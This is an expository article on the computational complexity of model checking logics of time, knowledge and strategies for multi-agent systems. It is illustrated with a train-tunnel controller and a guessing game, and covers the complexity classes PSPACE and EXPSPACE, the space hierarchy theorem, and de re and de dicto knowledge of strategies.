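# The complexity of verifying what agents know and which strategies they have

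## Models, time and knowledge in a system of agents

Model checking is a method for deciding by algorithm whether a given finite system satisfies a given formula. Engineers use it on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers, mostly with formulas about how a system changes over time. For a system of several agents, formulas can also describe what each agent knows, since it usually sees only part of the system, and which strategy it follows, meaning the rule by which it chooses its actions. Whether people can check real agent systems before deploying them depends partly on how much computation the check needs once the formula covers knowledge and strategies as well. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, analyzed one very expressive logic of this kind and found that the check needs memory exponential in the size of the input in the worst case, though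 two restricted versions of the logic need only polynomial memory.

### Model checking, testing and proof

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently developed model checking in the early 1980s. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) state the problem as deciding whether a formula f is true at a state s of a finite structure M. The structure is a graph whose nodes are the system's possible states and whose arrows are the possible steps between them. Each node is labelled with the basic facts true there.

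Testing shows how a system behaves only on the inputs the tester chose. A model checker searches every state that the model can reach, so when it reports that a property holds, the result covers all runs, including those nobody thought of trying. When the property fails, the checker usually produces a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. According to Clarke, some people use model checkers for that feature alone.

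Theorem proving is the other way to achieve full coverage. A person or program derives the property from axioms by rules of inference. Emerson recalls that the manual proofs of the 1960s and 1970s worked for small programs but took ingenuity and did not scale. An advantage of theorem proving is that a single proof can cover a system with infinitely many states. Uribe, in *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving*, therefore treats the two methods as complementary and surveys ways to combine them.

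Model checking has two standing weaknesses. First, n processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states, a problem known as state explosion. Second, a positive result applies to the model, and does not carry over to the real system if the model omits something that system can do. Sifakis notes that engineers can generate exact finite models of hardware fairly easily from circuit descriptions, while modelling software takes more work and more assumptions.

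### The train tunnel

A system with three agents is enough to make the definitions concrete. *Symbolic Model Checking Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) uses a tunnel shared by n trains, a variant of a scenario from *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002). Each train has its own track, but every track passes through the same tunnel, which has room for one train. A controller that cannot see the trains is supposed to prevent collisions. A train sends a request signal to ask to pass, and the controller sends an entry signal to admit it.

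With two trains, T1 and T2, seven variables describe the whole system.

| Variable | Values | Meaning | Who observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cst | Empty, Full | the controller's record; Full means that a train may be in the tunnel | controller |
| tst[T1], tst[T2] | Away, Waiting, Tunnel | the train's position | that train |
| wsig[T1], wsig[T2] | Red, Green | request signal; Green means that the train wants to pass | controller |
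| esig[T1], esig[T2] | Red, Green | entry signal; Green means that the train may enter | that train |

These variables allow 2 × 12 × 12 = 288 combinations of values. With ten trains there would be about 124 billion, so state explosion occurs even in a toy example.

In every round all three agents act at once. The controller chooses between Allow and Skip, and each train chooses among Wait, Enter, Leave and Skip. The actions work as follows:

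- Wait, from a train that is Away, makes it Waiting and turns its request signal Green.
- Allow, when cst is Empty, admits one of the trains that have asked. That train's entry signal turns Green, its request signal turns Red, and cst becomes Full. If both trains have asked, the model leaves open which one gets in.
- Enter, from a train that is Waiting, puts it in the Tunnel.
- Leave, from a train in the Tunnel, makes it Away, turns its entry signal Red and sets cst to Empty.

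Skip changes nothing, and neither does an action taken in the wrong circumstances. At the start, cst is Empty, both trains are Away and all four signals are Red. These rules allow a waiting train to enter on a red light, so whether the trains collide depends on how they behave.

Huang and van der Meyden formalize such a description as an *environment*, which consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition relation, an observation function for each agent, and a labelling of each state with the atomic facts true in it. The transition relation links each state and joint action (one action per agent) to at least one possible next state, so the system never gets stuck. The observation function Oᵢ maps each state to what agent i sees there. For T1, this is the pair of values of tst[T1] and esig[T1].

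The *local state* of agent i is what it sees in a state. To give agents memory, a modeller can make the local state a record of everything the agent has observed so far, but this requires more computation. A *global state* consists of the environment's state and the local states of all the agents. A *run* is an infinite sequence of global states that begins in an initial state and follows the transition relation at every step. A *point* (r, m) is run r at time m.

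Suppose both trains follow a rule that Huang and van der Meyden's program found for them. A train asks to pass when it is Away and its entry signal is Red, enters when it is Waiting and the signal is Green, leaves in the round after it entered, and otherwise skips. The controller can still choose Allow or Skip. Only eight of the 288 combinations can then occur. The table below shows five of them, listing each train's position, request signal and entry signal in that order. The other three, go2, in2 and out2, are go1, in1 and out1 with the trains swapped.

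| State | cst | T1 | T2 | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | Empty | Away, Red, Red | Away, Red, Red | both |
| both | Empty | Waiting, Green, Red | Waiting, Green, Red | both, go1, go2 |
| go1 | Full | Waiting, Red, Green | Waiting, Green, Red | in1 |
| in1 | Full | Tunnel, Red, Green | Waiting, Green, Red | out1 |
| out1 | Empty | Away, Red, Red | Waiting, Green, Red | both, go2 |

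In one run, the trains take turns forever: start, both, go1, in1, out1, go2, in2, out2, go1 and so on. In another, the controller always skips, and the system stays in "both".

### Formulas about time

Temporal logics add operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (∧, ∨, ¬). In linear-time logic, LTL, the formula X p means that p holds at the next moment, F p that p holds now or at some later moment, G p that p holds from now on, and p U q that p holds until q does. The basic safety property of the tunnel, that the trains are never inside together, is

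G ¬(T1 inside ∧ T2 inside).

The property that a train with a green light eventually enters is, for T1,

G (T1 waiting ∧ T1 green → F T1 inside).

An LTL formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do.

Computation tree logic (CTL) puts A or E in front of each of these operators. A means "on all runs from here" and E means "on some run from here". The two tunnel properties become AG ¬(T1 inside ∧ T2 inside) and AG (T1 waiting ∧ T1 green → AF T1 inside). CTL can also state that something remains possible. Clarke and colleagues give the example AG EF start, "the system can always be restarted", which no LTL formula expresses. This formula is false in the eight-state tunnel, because a train that has just left requests entry again at once, so the two trains are never both Away again.

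A third logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL and allows A and E before any combination of temporal operators. The CTL* formula E GF (T1 inside) means that on some run T1 passes through the tunnel again and again. It holds here because the trains can take turns.

The truth of an LTL formula depends on the run, while a CTL formula has a fixed value in each state. This difference matters for computation. In the state "both", where the two trains are waiting at red lights, the LTL formula F (T1 inside) is true if the controller admits T1 next and false if it skips for ever. The CTL formula EF (T1 inside) is true in "both" because some run leads T1 into the tunnel, and AF (T1 inside) is false there because some run does not.

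Each CTL formula therefore corresponds to a set of states, and an algorithm can compute these sets one after another, starting with the smallest parts of the formula. For AF (T1 inside), it starts with the states in which T1 is inside, here only in1. It then adds every state whose next states are all in the set already. This adds go1, whose only next state is in1. The next pass adds nothing, because "both" can lead back to itself and out2 can lead to "both", so the computation stops with the set {in1, go1}. Since go1 is the only state in which T1 waits at a green light, the second tunnel property holds for T1 in every state, and by symmetry for T2.

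For CTL, Clarke and colleagues report a running time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the length of the formula. For LTL, they report a running time that is also proportional to the size of the graph but exponential in the length of the formula. They consider this tolerable in many cases because formulas are usually short and graphs large.

### What an agent knows

Knowledge is defined in terms of what an agent observes. Agent i *knows* p at a point, written Kᵢ p, if p is true at every point of the system where i has the same local state, including points on other runs or at other times. The definition does not require the agent to reason or have a mind, so even a controller knows p if its current readings never occur when p is false.

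Suppose that the system is in in1, so that T1 is in the tunnel and T2 is waiting. The controller reads cst = Full, a red request signal for T1 and a green one for T2. Exactly two states produce these readings, go1 and in1. T2 is outside in both, so the controller knows that T2 is outside. T1 is still outside in go1 and inside in in1, so the controller does not know whether T1 is inside. (A controller that remembered the previous round would know, because the readings have just changed in go1 and have not changed in in1.)

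This knowledge depends on how the trains behave. If T2 could enter on a red light, its request signal would stay Green while it did so. The controller could then see the same readings with T2 in the tunnel, so it would no longer know that T2 is outside. In the older version of the scenario, Van der Hoek and Wooldridge allowed trains to linger in any position, and found that a train outside the tunnel does not know whether the other one is inside. In the eight-state system, a train that is Away does know. T1, for example, sees the pair Away, Red only in start and out1, and T2 is outside in both.

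Two further notions apply to groups of agents. The first, *distributed knowledge*, written D with the group as index, is what the members could deduce by pooling their information. The group has distributed knowledge of p if p is true at every point that no member can tell apart from the actual one. In out1, T1 has just left and T2 is waiting. From what T1 sees, the state could be start or out1, so T1 knows that the tunnel is empty but not whether T2 is waiting. From what T2 sees, the state could be "both", go1, in1 or out1, so T2 knows that it is waiting but not whether the tunnel is empty. Only out1 fits both views, so the two trains have distributed knowledge that T2 is waiting and the tunnel is empty, which neither knows alone.

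*Common knowledge* is much more demanding. Everyone in the group knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In terms of points, p must be true at every point that can be reached by a chain of steps, each between two points that some member of the group cannot tell apart. In in1 all three agents know that T2 is outside, but this is not common knowledge, because two steps lead from in1 to in2, where T2 is in the tunnel. T2 sees only that it is waiting at a red light, so it cannot exclude that the state is "both". In "both", T1 is waiting at a red light too and cannot exclude in2. So T2 does not know that T1 knows that T2 is outside. By contrast, it is common knowledge at every moment that the trains are not in the tunnel together, because this is true in all eight states.

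### The first model checkers for knowledge

Logicians had studied knowledge since the 1960s, and early attempts at automatic verification used theorem proving, in which the system is described by axioms and the specification is derived from them. According to Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, this approach was little used on concrete systems, partly because of the computational complexity of the logics. Halpern and Vardi (1991), in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto*, proposed checking the specification against a model of the system instead. The first results for systems of agents came only at the end of the 1990s, when van der Meyden and Shilov analysed the complexity of checking what agents with perfect memory know.

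Early practical work used tools made for other logics. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge used MOCHA, a model checker with no knowledge operators, so they translated statements about knowledge by hand. To check that an agent in local state s knows p, they checked that p holds in every reachable state in which the agent's local state is s. They used this method to confirm that a train inside the tunnel knows that the other train is not in it.

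MCK, from the University of New South Wales, had knowledge operators built in. The *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014) dates the tool's first version to 2003, and Lomuscio and Penczek, in *Symbolic model checking for temporal-epistemic logic*, call it the first available model checker for temporal-epistemic logic, which combines time and knowledge. But Gammie and van der Meyden write in *MCK* that other systems had already implemented some model checking for knowledge, and that MCK differed from them in its choice of temporal languages and of ways to interpret knowledge. An agent's knowledge can rest on its present observation alone, on that observation plus a clock, or on everything it has observed.

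The demonstration of MCK uses a robot that moves one position per round along a line numbered from 0 to 7. Its sensor gives the position with an error of at most one. The robot's goal is to stop between positions 2 and 4, and it stops once the sensor shows 3 or more. MCK confirmed that, if the robot's knowledge depends only on its current observation, the sensor shows 3 or more exactly when the robot knows that it is in the goal region. With perfect memory, this equivalence fails after two rounds, because the robot can then work out from the number of its observations that it is at position 2, even when the sensor shows less than 3.

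## What PSPACE-complete and EXPSPACE-complete mean

Complexity theorists classify problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them as the input grows. They mostly study decision problems, whose answer is yes or no. In model checking, the input is a model and a formula. The length n of an input is the number of symbols needed to write it down. Theorists measure an algorithm's time or memory use at length n by the most it uses on any input of that length, so one difficult input makes the measure high even if all the others are easy.

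The main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, an input of length 100 takes a millisecond if the algorithm needs n³ steps and about 40 trillion years if it needs 2ⁿ.

### Five classes of problems

| Class | What an algorithm may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | checking a CTL formula on a full list of states |
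| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution | finding a large group of mutual friends |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, any amount of time | checking an LTL formula |
| EXPTIME | exponential time | deciding whether White can force a win on an n × n chessboard |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory, any amount of time | checking a formula of epistemic strategy logic |

"Exponential" here covers 2 to the power of any polynomial in n. The classes depend little on the type of computer. For memory, *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) notes that essentially every machine model yields the same classes if one counts all the bits in storage.

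NP needs a longer explanation. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is much faster than trying all groups of 300. But if someone hands over a list of 300 names, a program can confirm it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Such a list is a *certificate*. A problem is in NP if every input with the answer yes has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and no input with the answer no has one. (In the general form of the friends problem, the size of the group is part of the input.)

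The five classes form a chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ EXPSPACE.

P lies inside NP because an algorithm that can find the answer by itself doesn't need a certificate. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try all certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory. In the Facebook example, the program only has to store one group of 300 at a time, although it may run for longer than the age of the universe.

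PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME because a program with s bits of memory can be in only about 2ˢ different situations. If it returns to an earlier one, it repeats itself forever, so a program that stops must do so within about 2ˢ steps. The last inclusion holds because a program that runs for exponential time can write to at most exponentially many memory cells.

### Reductions and completeness

A *reduction* from one problem to another is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every input of the first into an input of the second with the same answer. Anyone with an algorithm for the second problem can then solve the first by translating its inputs.

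In *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, Huang and van der Meyden remove the operator A, "on all runs from here", from formulas of CTL* with knowledge. They add an agent to the model that observes the entire state, which in the tunnel means all seven variables. Like their other agents, it can also see a clock. This agent knows that something will happen exactly when it happens on every run from the present state, so they replace each A with "the extra agent knows that" and each E with "the extra agent does not know that not". The result is an LTL formula with knowledge operators, hardly longer than the original, so an algorithm for LTL with knowledge also handles CTL* with knowledge.

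A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. An efficient algorithm for one complete problem would give efficient algorithms for the entire class. By Fortnow's count, tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, and model checking for the full epistemic strategy logic is EXPSPACE-complete.

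### What the space hierarchy theorem settles

Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis proved in 1965 that programs can solve more problems with more memory. Their result, the space hierarchy theorem, implies that PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE. The proof constructs a problem that programs can solve with exponential memory but not with polynomial memory.

A program D takes as input the text of some program M followed by padding, such as a row of zeros. If the whole input has length n, D sets aside about 2ⁿ memory cells and uses them to simulate M on this same input. When M answers yes or no, D gives the opposite answer. If M runs out of the allotted memory, or runs for so long that it must be repeating itself, D stops and answers no. D therefore always stops, and it uses exponential memory.

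Suppose some program M gave the same answers as D but used only polynomial memory, say n⁵ cells. With enough padding, 2ⁿ is far larger than n⁵, so D can finish simulating M on M's own text. D then gives the opposite of M's answer, which contradicts the assumption. So no program with polynomial memory solves the problem D solves.

It follows that no EXPSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-memory algorithm. D's problem reduces to every such problem, so if one had a polynomial-memory algorithm, the translation followed by that algorithm would solve D's problem in polynomial memory. There is no polynomial-time algorithm either, because P lies inside PSPACE. Both results hold for epistemic strategy logic and do not depend on any unproved conjecture.

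### P and PSPACE in December 2026

No comparable theorem exists for PSPACE-complete problems. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would make P equal to PSPACE. Almost all theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that they differ, since NP lies inside PSPACE. Wenner (2009) concludes in *P vs. PSPACE* that anyone who believes P ≠ NP should attack the easier question of P versus PSPACE first.

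Several related questions were settled in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c > 0. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm has an exponent of the order of n · log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Its running time is still far above any polynomial. Extending this approach to subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require lowering the exponent to n raised to a power that tends to zero, and the result is far from that.

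In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which is an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity, but wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Unrestricted programs may be much more powerful than such circuits. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports lowering his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result and raising it to 96% after the November one. Writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, Fortnow still called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. A proof of P = PSPACE would have settled that problem, so none was known by then, and no proof of P ≠ PSPACE has appeared either.

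The most direct progress on P versus PSPACE came from Williams, who found that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine needs only about √(t log t) memory. The best earlier bound, from the 1970s, was t / log t. Combined with the space hierarchy theorem, the new bound implies that some problems solvable with n cells of memory take nearly n² steps. If all such problems took at most n^1.9 steps, Williams's result would let them be solved with about n^0.95 cells, up to a small factor. But the hierarchy theorem implies that n cells are enough to solve some problems that this smaller amount of memory can't. The previous lower bounds for general machines were only of the order of n log n. Proving P ≠ PSPACE would require such a bound for n³, n⁴ and every higher power.

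The difference between "proved" and "believed" has little practical effect when checking agent systems, because nobody has a fast general algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems. It does matter when claiming that no efficient method can exist, which is proved for the full epistemic strategy logic but is a well-supported conjecture for its PSPACE fragments.

### Why short proofs cannot exist for every instance

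One might hope to leave the hard work to a powerful prover, such as a mathematician or an AI system. The prover would produce a proof that the model satisfies the formula, and a simple program would check it.

No sound proof system with fast checking has short proofs for all true instances of an EXPSPACE-complete problem. If every true instance had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, the proofs would be certificates and the problem would be in NP by definition. NP lies inside PSPACE, and the hierarchy theorem excludes EXPSPACE-complete problems from PSPACE. So for any such proof system and any polynomial limit on length, infinitely many true instances have no proof within the limit. A more capable prover does not help with these instances, because the short proofs do not exist. The same holds for false instances and short refutations, since swapping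 yes and no in an exponential-memory algorithm does not change how much memory it uses.

The argument does not rule out short proofs for many instances, perhaps including most of those that engineers care about. It also does not rule out long proofs. A complete record of the model checker's computation proves its answer, but it may be far too long to store or read.

Theorists conjecture that some true instances of PSPACE-complete problems have no short certificates. If all of them did, NP would equal PSPACE, which theorists doubt. A failing binary counter illustrates why. Suppose a system counts upwards in binary with 40 on/off variables and fails when all 40 are on. Its description fits on a page, but the obvious evidence for the failure is the run that leads to it, which has about a trillion steps. For a counter, an easy argument can replace the run, but nobody knows a general way to find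 such an argument for an arbitrary set of rules.

PSPACE problems do have interactive proofs, in which the checker works in polynomial time but may toss coins, ask the prover a series of questions, and accept a small probability of error. The problems with such proofs form the class IP, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, recalls the theorem that IP = PSPACE. So a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a fast checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem by answering its questions. EXPSPACE-complete problems have no such proofs, because they lie outside PSPACE.

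### What completeness leaves open

Completeness describes how hard the worst inputs are as n grows without limit. It does not identify the hard instances or show how common they are. Any finite set of instances is formally easy, since a program could store the answers in a table. An engineer checking a controller cares about one model and a few formulas, which may be much easier than the worst case.

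Completeness also does not determine the input size at which a problem becomes hard. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential, yet it is faster than one that takes n³ steps for every n from 2 to about 3,500. The lower bound for EXPSPACE-complete problems is similarly loose. Suppose that the reduction from D's problem turns inputs of length n into inputs of length n³. D's problem needs about 2ⁿ memory, so the complete problem needs about that much at length m = n³, which is 2 to the power of the cube root of m. For m = 1,000 the bound would be only about a thousand cells, and for m = 1,000,000 it would be 2¹⁰⁰, which no computer could hold. Both this problem and one whose memory grows as 2ᵐ can be EXPSPACE-complete.

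The October result on 3-SAT is a real example of the same looseness. Both 3-SAT and the yes-or-no form of the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for a short tour through a list of cities, are NP-complete. Yet according to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm doesn't speed up Traveling Salesman, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain is lost.

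Experience with practical software has made theorists more relaxed about completeness. Computer science textbooks once implied that one should give up on a problem after proving it NP-complete. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow calls the proof a starting point for trying other approaches, because good tools now solve many practical instances of such problems.

### Cost in the model and cost in the formula

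*Combined complexity* measures how the time or memory needed for model checking grows with the size of the model and formula together. This can mislead, because models are usually large and formulas short. Huang and van der Meyden's *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* also considers *model complexity*, where the formula is fixed and only the model varies, and *formula complexity*, where the model is fixed and only the formula varies.

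For CTL, the combined, formula and model complexity are all polynomial. For LTL, the combined and formula complexity are PSPACE-complete, but the model complexity is polynomial. The difficulty of LTL thus comes from the formula, as the running time that Clarke and colleagues report suggests. If, for instance, the number of steps is the number of states multiplied by 2 to the power of the formula's length, checking a formula of length 10 on a model with a million states takes about a billion steps. Doubling the number of states doubles the number of steps, while adding ten symbols to the formula multiplies it by about a thousand.

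Knowledge operators fit into CTL at little cost if agents know only what they observe at the moment. To find the states in which agent i knows p, the CTL algorithm sorts the states into groups that look the same to i and keeps each group in which p is true throughout. T1 sorts the eight tunnel states into four groups:

- start and out1, where T1 is Away and its entry signal is Red
- both, go2, in2 and out2, where T1 is Waiting at Red
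- go1, where T1 is Waiting at Green
- in1, where T1 is in the Tunnel at Green

T2 is inside the tunnel only in state in2, so the only states in which T1 knows that T2 is outside are start, out1, go1 and in1. The sorting takes polynomial time, so CTL with observational knowledge remains in P. But Kong and Lomuscio (2017) prove in *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL\*K Specifications* that checking CTL* with knowledge is PSPACE-complete even with a full list of states. This is unsurprising, since CTL* contains LTL.

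### Explicit and compact descriptions

All these figures assume an *explicit* description, in which the input lists every state and every transition. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, call the problem very tractable for LTL and CTL on an explicit model but consider writing out such a model impractical. Engineers almost always supply a *compact* description instead, consisting of variables and rules from which a program can generate the states. The number of states can then be exponential in the length of the input.

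The tunnel example shows the difference. With n trains, there are 1 + 3n variables and 2 × 12ⁿ assignments of values to them. The controller has two actions and each train has four, so there are 2 × 4ⁿ joint actions. An explicit transition table needs at least one entry for each combination of assignment and joint action.

| Trains | Variables | Assignments | Joint actions | Entries in the transition table |
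|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 288 | 32 | 9,216 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,456 | 128 | 442,368 |
| 4 | 13 | 41,472 | 512 | 21,233,664 |

Each additional train adds three variables and a few rules to the compact description, but makes the explicit table 48 times as long. A modeller could leave out the assignments that never occur, such as the 280 that drop out when two trains follow the rule from the first example. But finding them requires exploring the system, which is a large part of the work of model checking.

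An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the explicit table may therefore take exponential time in the length of the compact description. The running time is the same, but it is measured against a much shorter input. So a complexity result for model checking means little unless the reader knows which form of input it assumes.

Lomuscio and Raimondi's *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications* analyzes CTL with observational knowledge for compact input, where the model is a set of programs that run side by side. It shows that model checking is PSPACE-complete for such input and applies the analysis to the input of two model checkers for agents, MCMAS and Verics.

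The problem is PSPACE-hard because a system with a short description can simulate any program that uses polynomial memory. The system has one on/off variable for each bit of the program's memory and a few more for its current position in the code. Its initial state holds the program's input, and its rules carry out one step of the program. The program answers yes exactly if the system satisfies the CTL formula EF accept, "the system can reach a state in which the program has answered yes". The system's description has polynomial length, so this reduces every problem in PSPACE to this one. The formula contains no knowledge operator and is the same for every program and input. With compact input, the model alone can therefore make the problem PSPACE-hard, even when the formula is short.

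Membership in PSPACE requires an algorithm that never stores the list of states. Walter Savitch published the main idea in 1970. To decide whether a system can get from state s to state t in at most 2ᵏ steps, the algorithm tries every possible midpoint. For each one, it uses the same method to check whether the system can get from s to the midpoint and from the midpoint to t, each in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. With four trains there are 41,472 assignments, so 16 bits are enough to number them, and 16 rounds of halving are enough to cover any run that doesn't repeat one. Storing three states for each round takes fewer than a thousand bits, while a list with one bit per assignment would take 41,472.

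The algorithm handles the other operators similarly. To decide whether agent i knows p in a state, it goes through all assignments one at a time, reusing the same memory, and checks that p is true in every reachable assignment that looks the same to i. For "on some run p is always true", it searches for a run through states where p holds that returns to a state it has already visited. When operators are nested, the algorithm calls itself on the inner formula. The depth of these calls is at most the length of the formula, so the total memory stays polynomial. The running time would be impractically long because the algorithm recomputes the same facts repeatedly, so practical model checkers store sets of states instead.

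## Stating what agents know about strategies

The eight-state tunnel model includes the trains' rule, so a formula about the model can describe what happens when both trains follow that rule, but not whether T1 has a better rule or what T1 could work out if it learned how T2 behaves. A logic needs a way to refer to strategies to express these questions.

### Strategies that an agent can follow

Huang and van der Meyden define a *strategy* for an agent as a function that assigns to each state of the environment a non-empty set of the agent's actions. If the set always contains exactly one action, the strategy is *deterministic*. Otherwise the agent may take any action in the set. A *joint strategy* consists of one strategy for every agent.

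These strategies are *memoryless*, because they depend only on the present state. A *history-based* strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose T1 wants to rest for exactly one round after each trip. It sees Away, Red both when it has just left the tunnel and one round later. A deterministic rule based only on what T1 currently sees makes it either ask again at once or never ask again. To rest for one round, T1 has to remember the previous round. History-based strategies can make model checking undecidable, so Huang and van der Meyden work with memoryless ones.

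Some strategies are impossible to follow because the agent lacks the information they require. Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, describes a guessing game that shows this. Player A secretly picks 0 or 1, and then player B picks 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins if they differ. On B's turn there are two possible states, which look the same to B. B has four deterministic strategies for this turn:

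| B's strategy | If A picked 0 | If A picked 1 | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | if A picked 1 |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | if A picked 0 |
| copy | 0 | 1 | never |
| opposite | 1 | 0 | always |

"Opposite" always wins, but B cannot carry it out without knowing A's number. A strategy is *uniform* if it chooses the same actions in any two states that look the same to the agent. Only the first two strategies in the table are uniform, and neither guarantees a win.

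Uniformity also reduces the number of strategies. In the tunnel, T1 has six views (three positions times two colours of its entry signal) and four actions, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 deterministic uniform strategies. If T1 could choose separately in each of the 288 states, it would have 4²⁸⁸ strategies, a number with 174 digits.

### Knowing that a winning strategy exists

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which replaces the A and E of CTL with statements about what groups of agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨S⟩⟩ G p means that the agents in group S have a strategy that keeps p true forever, whatever the other agents do. The operators X, F and U can take the place of G.

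In the tunnel model with no rule imposed on the trains, ⟨⟨T1⟩⟩ G ¬(T1 inside ∧ T2 inside) is true at the start, because T1 can prevent a collision by always skipping. The same formula is false with the controller in place of T1, because a waiting train can enter on a red light and the controller alone cannot prevent a collision.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added the knowledge operators K, D and C to ATL and called the result alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). In their version, agents choose actions as if they could see the entire state, so "opposite" would be a winning strategy for B in the guessing game. Jonker and Schobbens objected that this defeats the purpose of modelling what agents observe, and proposed allowing only uniform strategies. Huang and van der Meyden agree.

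Restricting ATEL to uniform strategies does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that A has picked 0. "Always 1" is a uniform strategy that wins from this state, so ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ X (B wins) is true. If A has picked 1, the formula is true as well, because "always 0" wins. It is therefore true in both states that B considers possible, which makes

K_B ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ X (B wins)

true. (The underscore marks an index, so K_B p means that B knows p.) B knows that some uniform strategy wins but does not know which one. Logicians call this *de dicto* knowledge of a strategy. To be sure of winning, B would need *de re* knowledge, meaning that there is one particular strategy that B knows will win.

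An agent can also have a winning strategy without knowing, even de dicto, that it has one. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) gives an example from games in which a runner moves through a network while an opponent deletes connections. If the players see only how many connections lead out of the runner's current position, one of them may have a winning strategy and not know it.

Jamroga and van der Hoek introduced an operator for de re knowledge, which is true when one group has a single strategy that a second group knows will achieve p. The operator has different versions, depending on whether everyone in the second group knows this, or the group has distributed or common knowledge of it. Other researchers proposed operators that combine strategies and knowledge in slightly different ways. Huang and van der Meyden wanted to build all of these from a few simple operators.

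### Strategies inside the global state

In ATL and ATEL, runs don't record which strategies generated them. Two runs can pass through the same state under different strategies, and the value of a knowledge operator in that state can't depend on which strategies are in use. Huang and van der Meyden therefore add each agent's strategy to the global state. Every agent chooses a strategy at the beginning of a run and keeps it throughout. They call the resulting system *strategy space*. It contains the runs of all the joint strategies that the modeller allows, for instance all uniform ones.

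The *strategic index* σ(i) is a name for agent i's strategy. Formally it works like an extra agent that takes no actions and sees only which strategy i is using. It can therefore be a member of a group in the operator D for distributed knowledge:

- D_{i, σ(i)} p means that p follows from what i observes now together with i's own strategy.
- D_{i, σ(i), σ(j)} p means that p follows from what i observes now together with i's own strategy and j's strategy.

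The plain operator K_i uses only i's observation, so it does not even take i's own strategy into account.

Suppose the trains may follow any uniform strategies, and both in fact follow the rule from the first example. The system is in go1, where T1 is waiting at a green light and T2 at a red one. How much T1 can deduce depends on which strategies it takes into account:

| Operator | T1 will be inside in the next round | T2 is outside now |
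|---|---|---|
| K_T1 | does not follow | does not follow |
| D_{T1, σ(T1)} | follows | does not follow |
| D_{T1, σ(T1), σ(T2)} | follows | follows |

T1 cannot deduce from its observation alone that it will enter the tunnel, because under some strategies a train skips at a green light. T1 can deduce this if it also takes its own strategy into account, but it still cannot tell where T2 is, since T2 might enter on red and could already be in the tunnel. T1 can deduce that T2 is outside, and that T1 can enter without a collision, only if it takes T2's strategy into account as well.

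Strategic indices make the special operator of ATL unnecessary. Let e be the name for the state of the environment, so that K_e p means that p follows from that state. Then ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ X (B wins) becomes

¬K_e ¬D_{e, σ(B)} X (B wins).

The first part, ¬K_e ¬, selects a strategy for B by moving to some point with the same environment state but possibly different strategies. The second part requires that B wins at every point with that environment state and that strategy for B, whatever the other agents' strategies are.

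The two kinds of knowledge about strategies now differ visibly:

- de dicto: K_B ¬K_e ¬D_{e, σ(B)} X (B wins)
- de re: ¬K_e ¬D_{B, σ(B)} X (B wins)

In the de dicto formula, B may use a different strategy to win from each state it considers possible. In the de re formula, one strategy has to win from every state that looks the same to B. In the guessing game, the first formula is true and the second is false.

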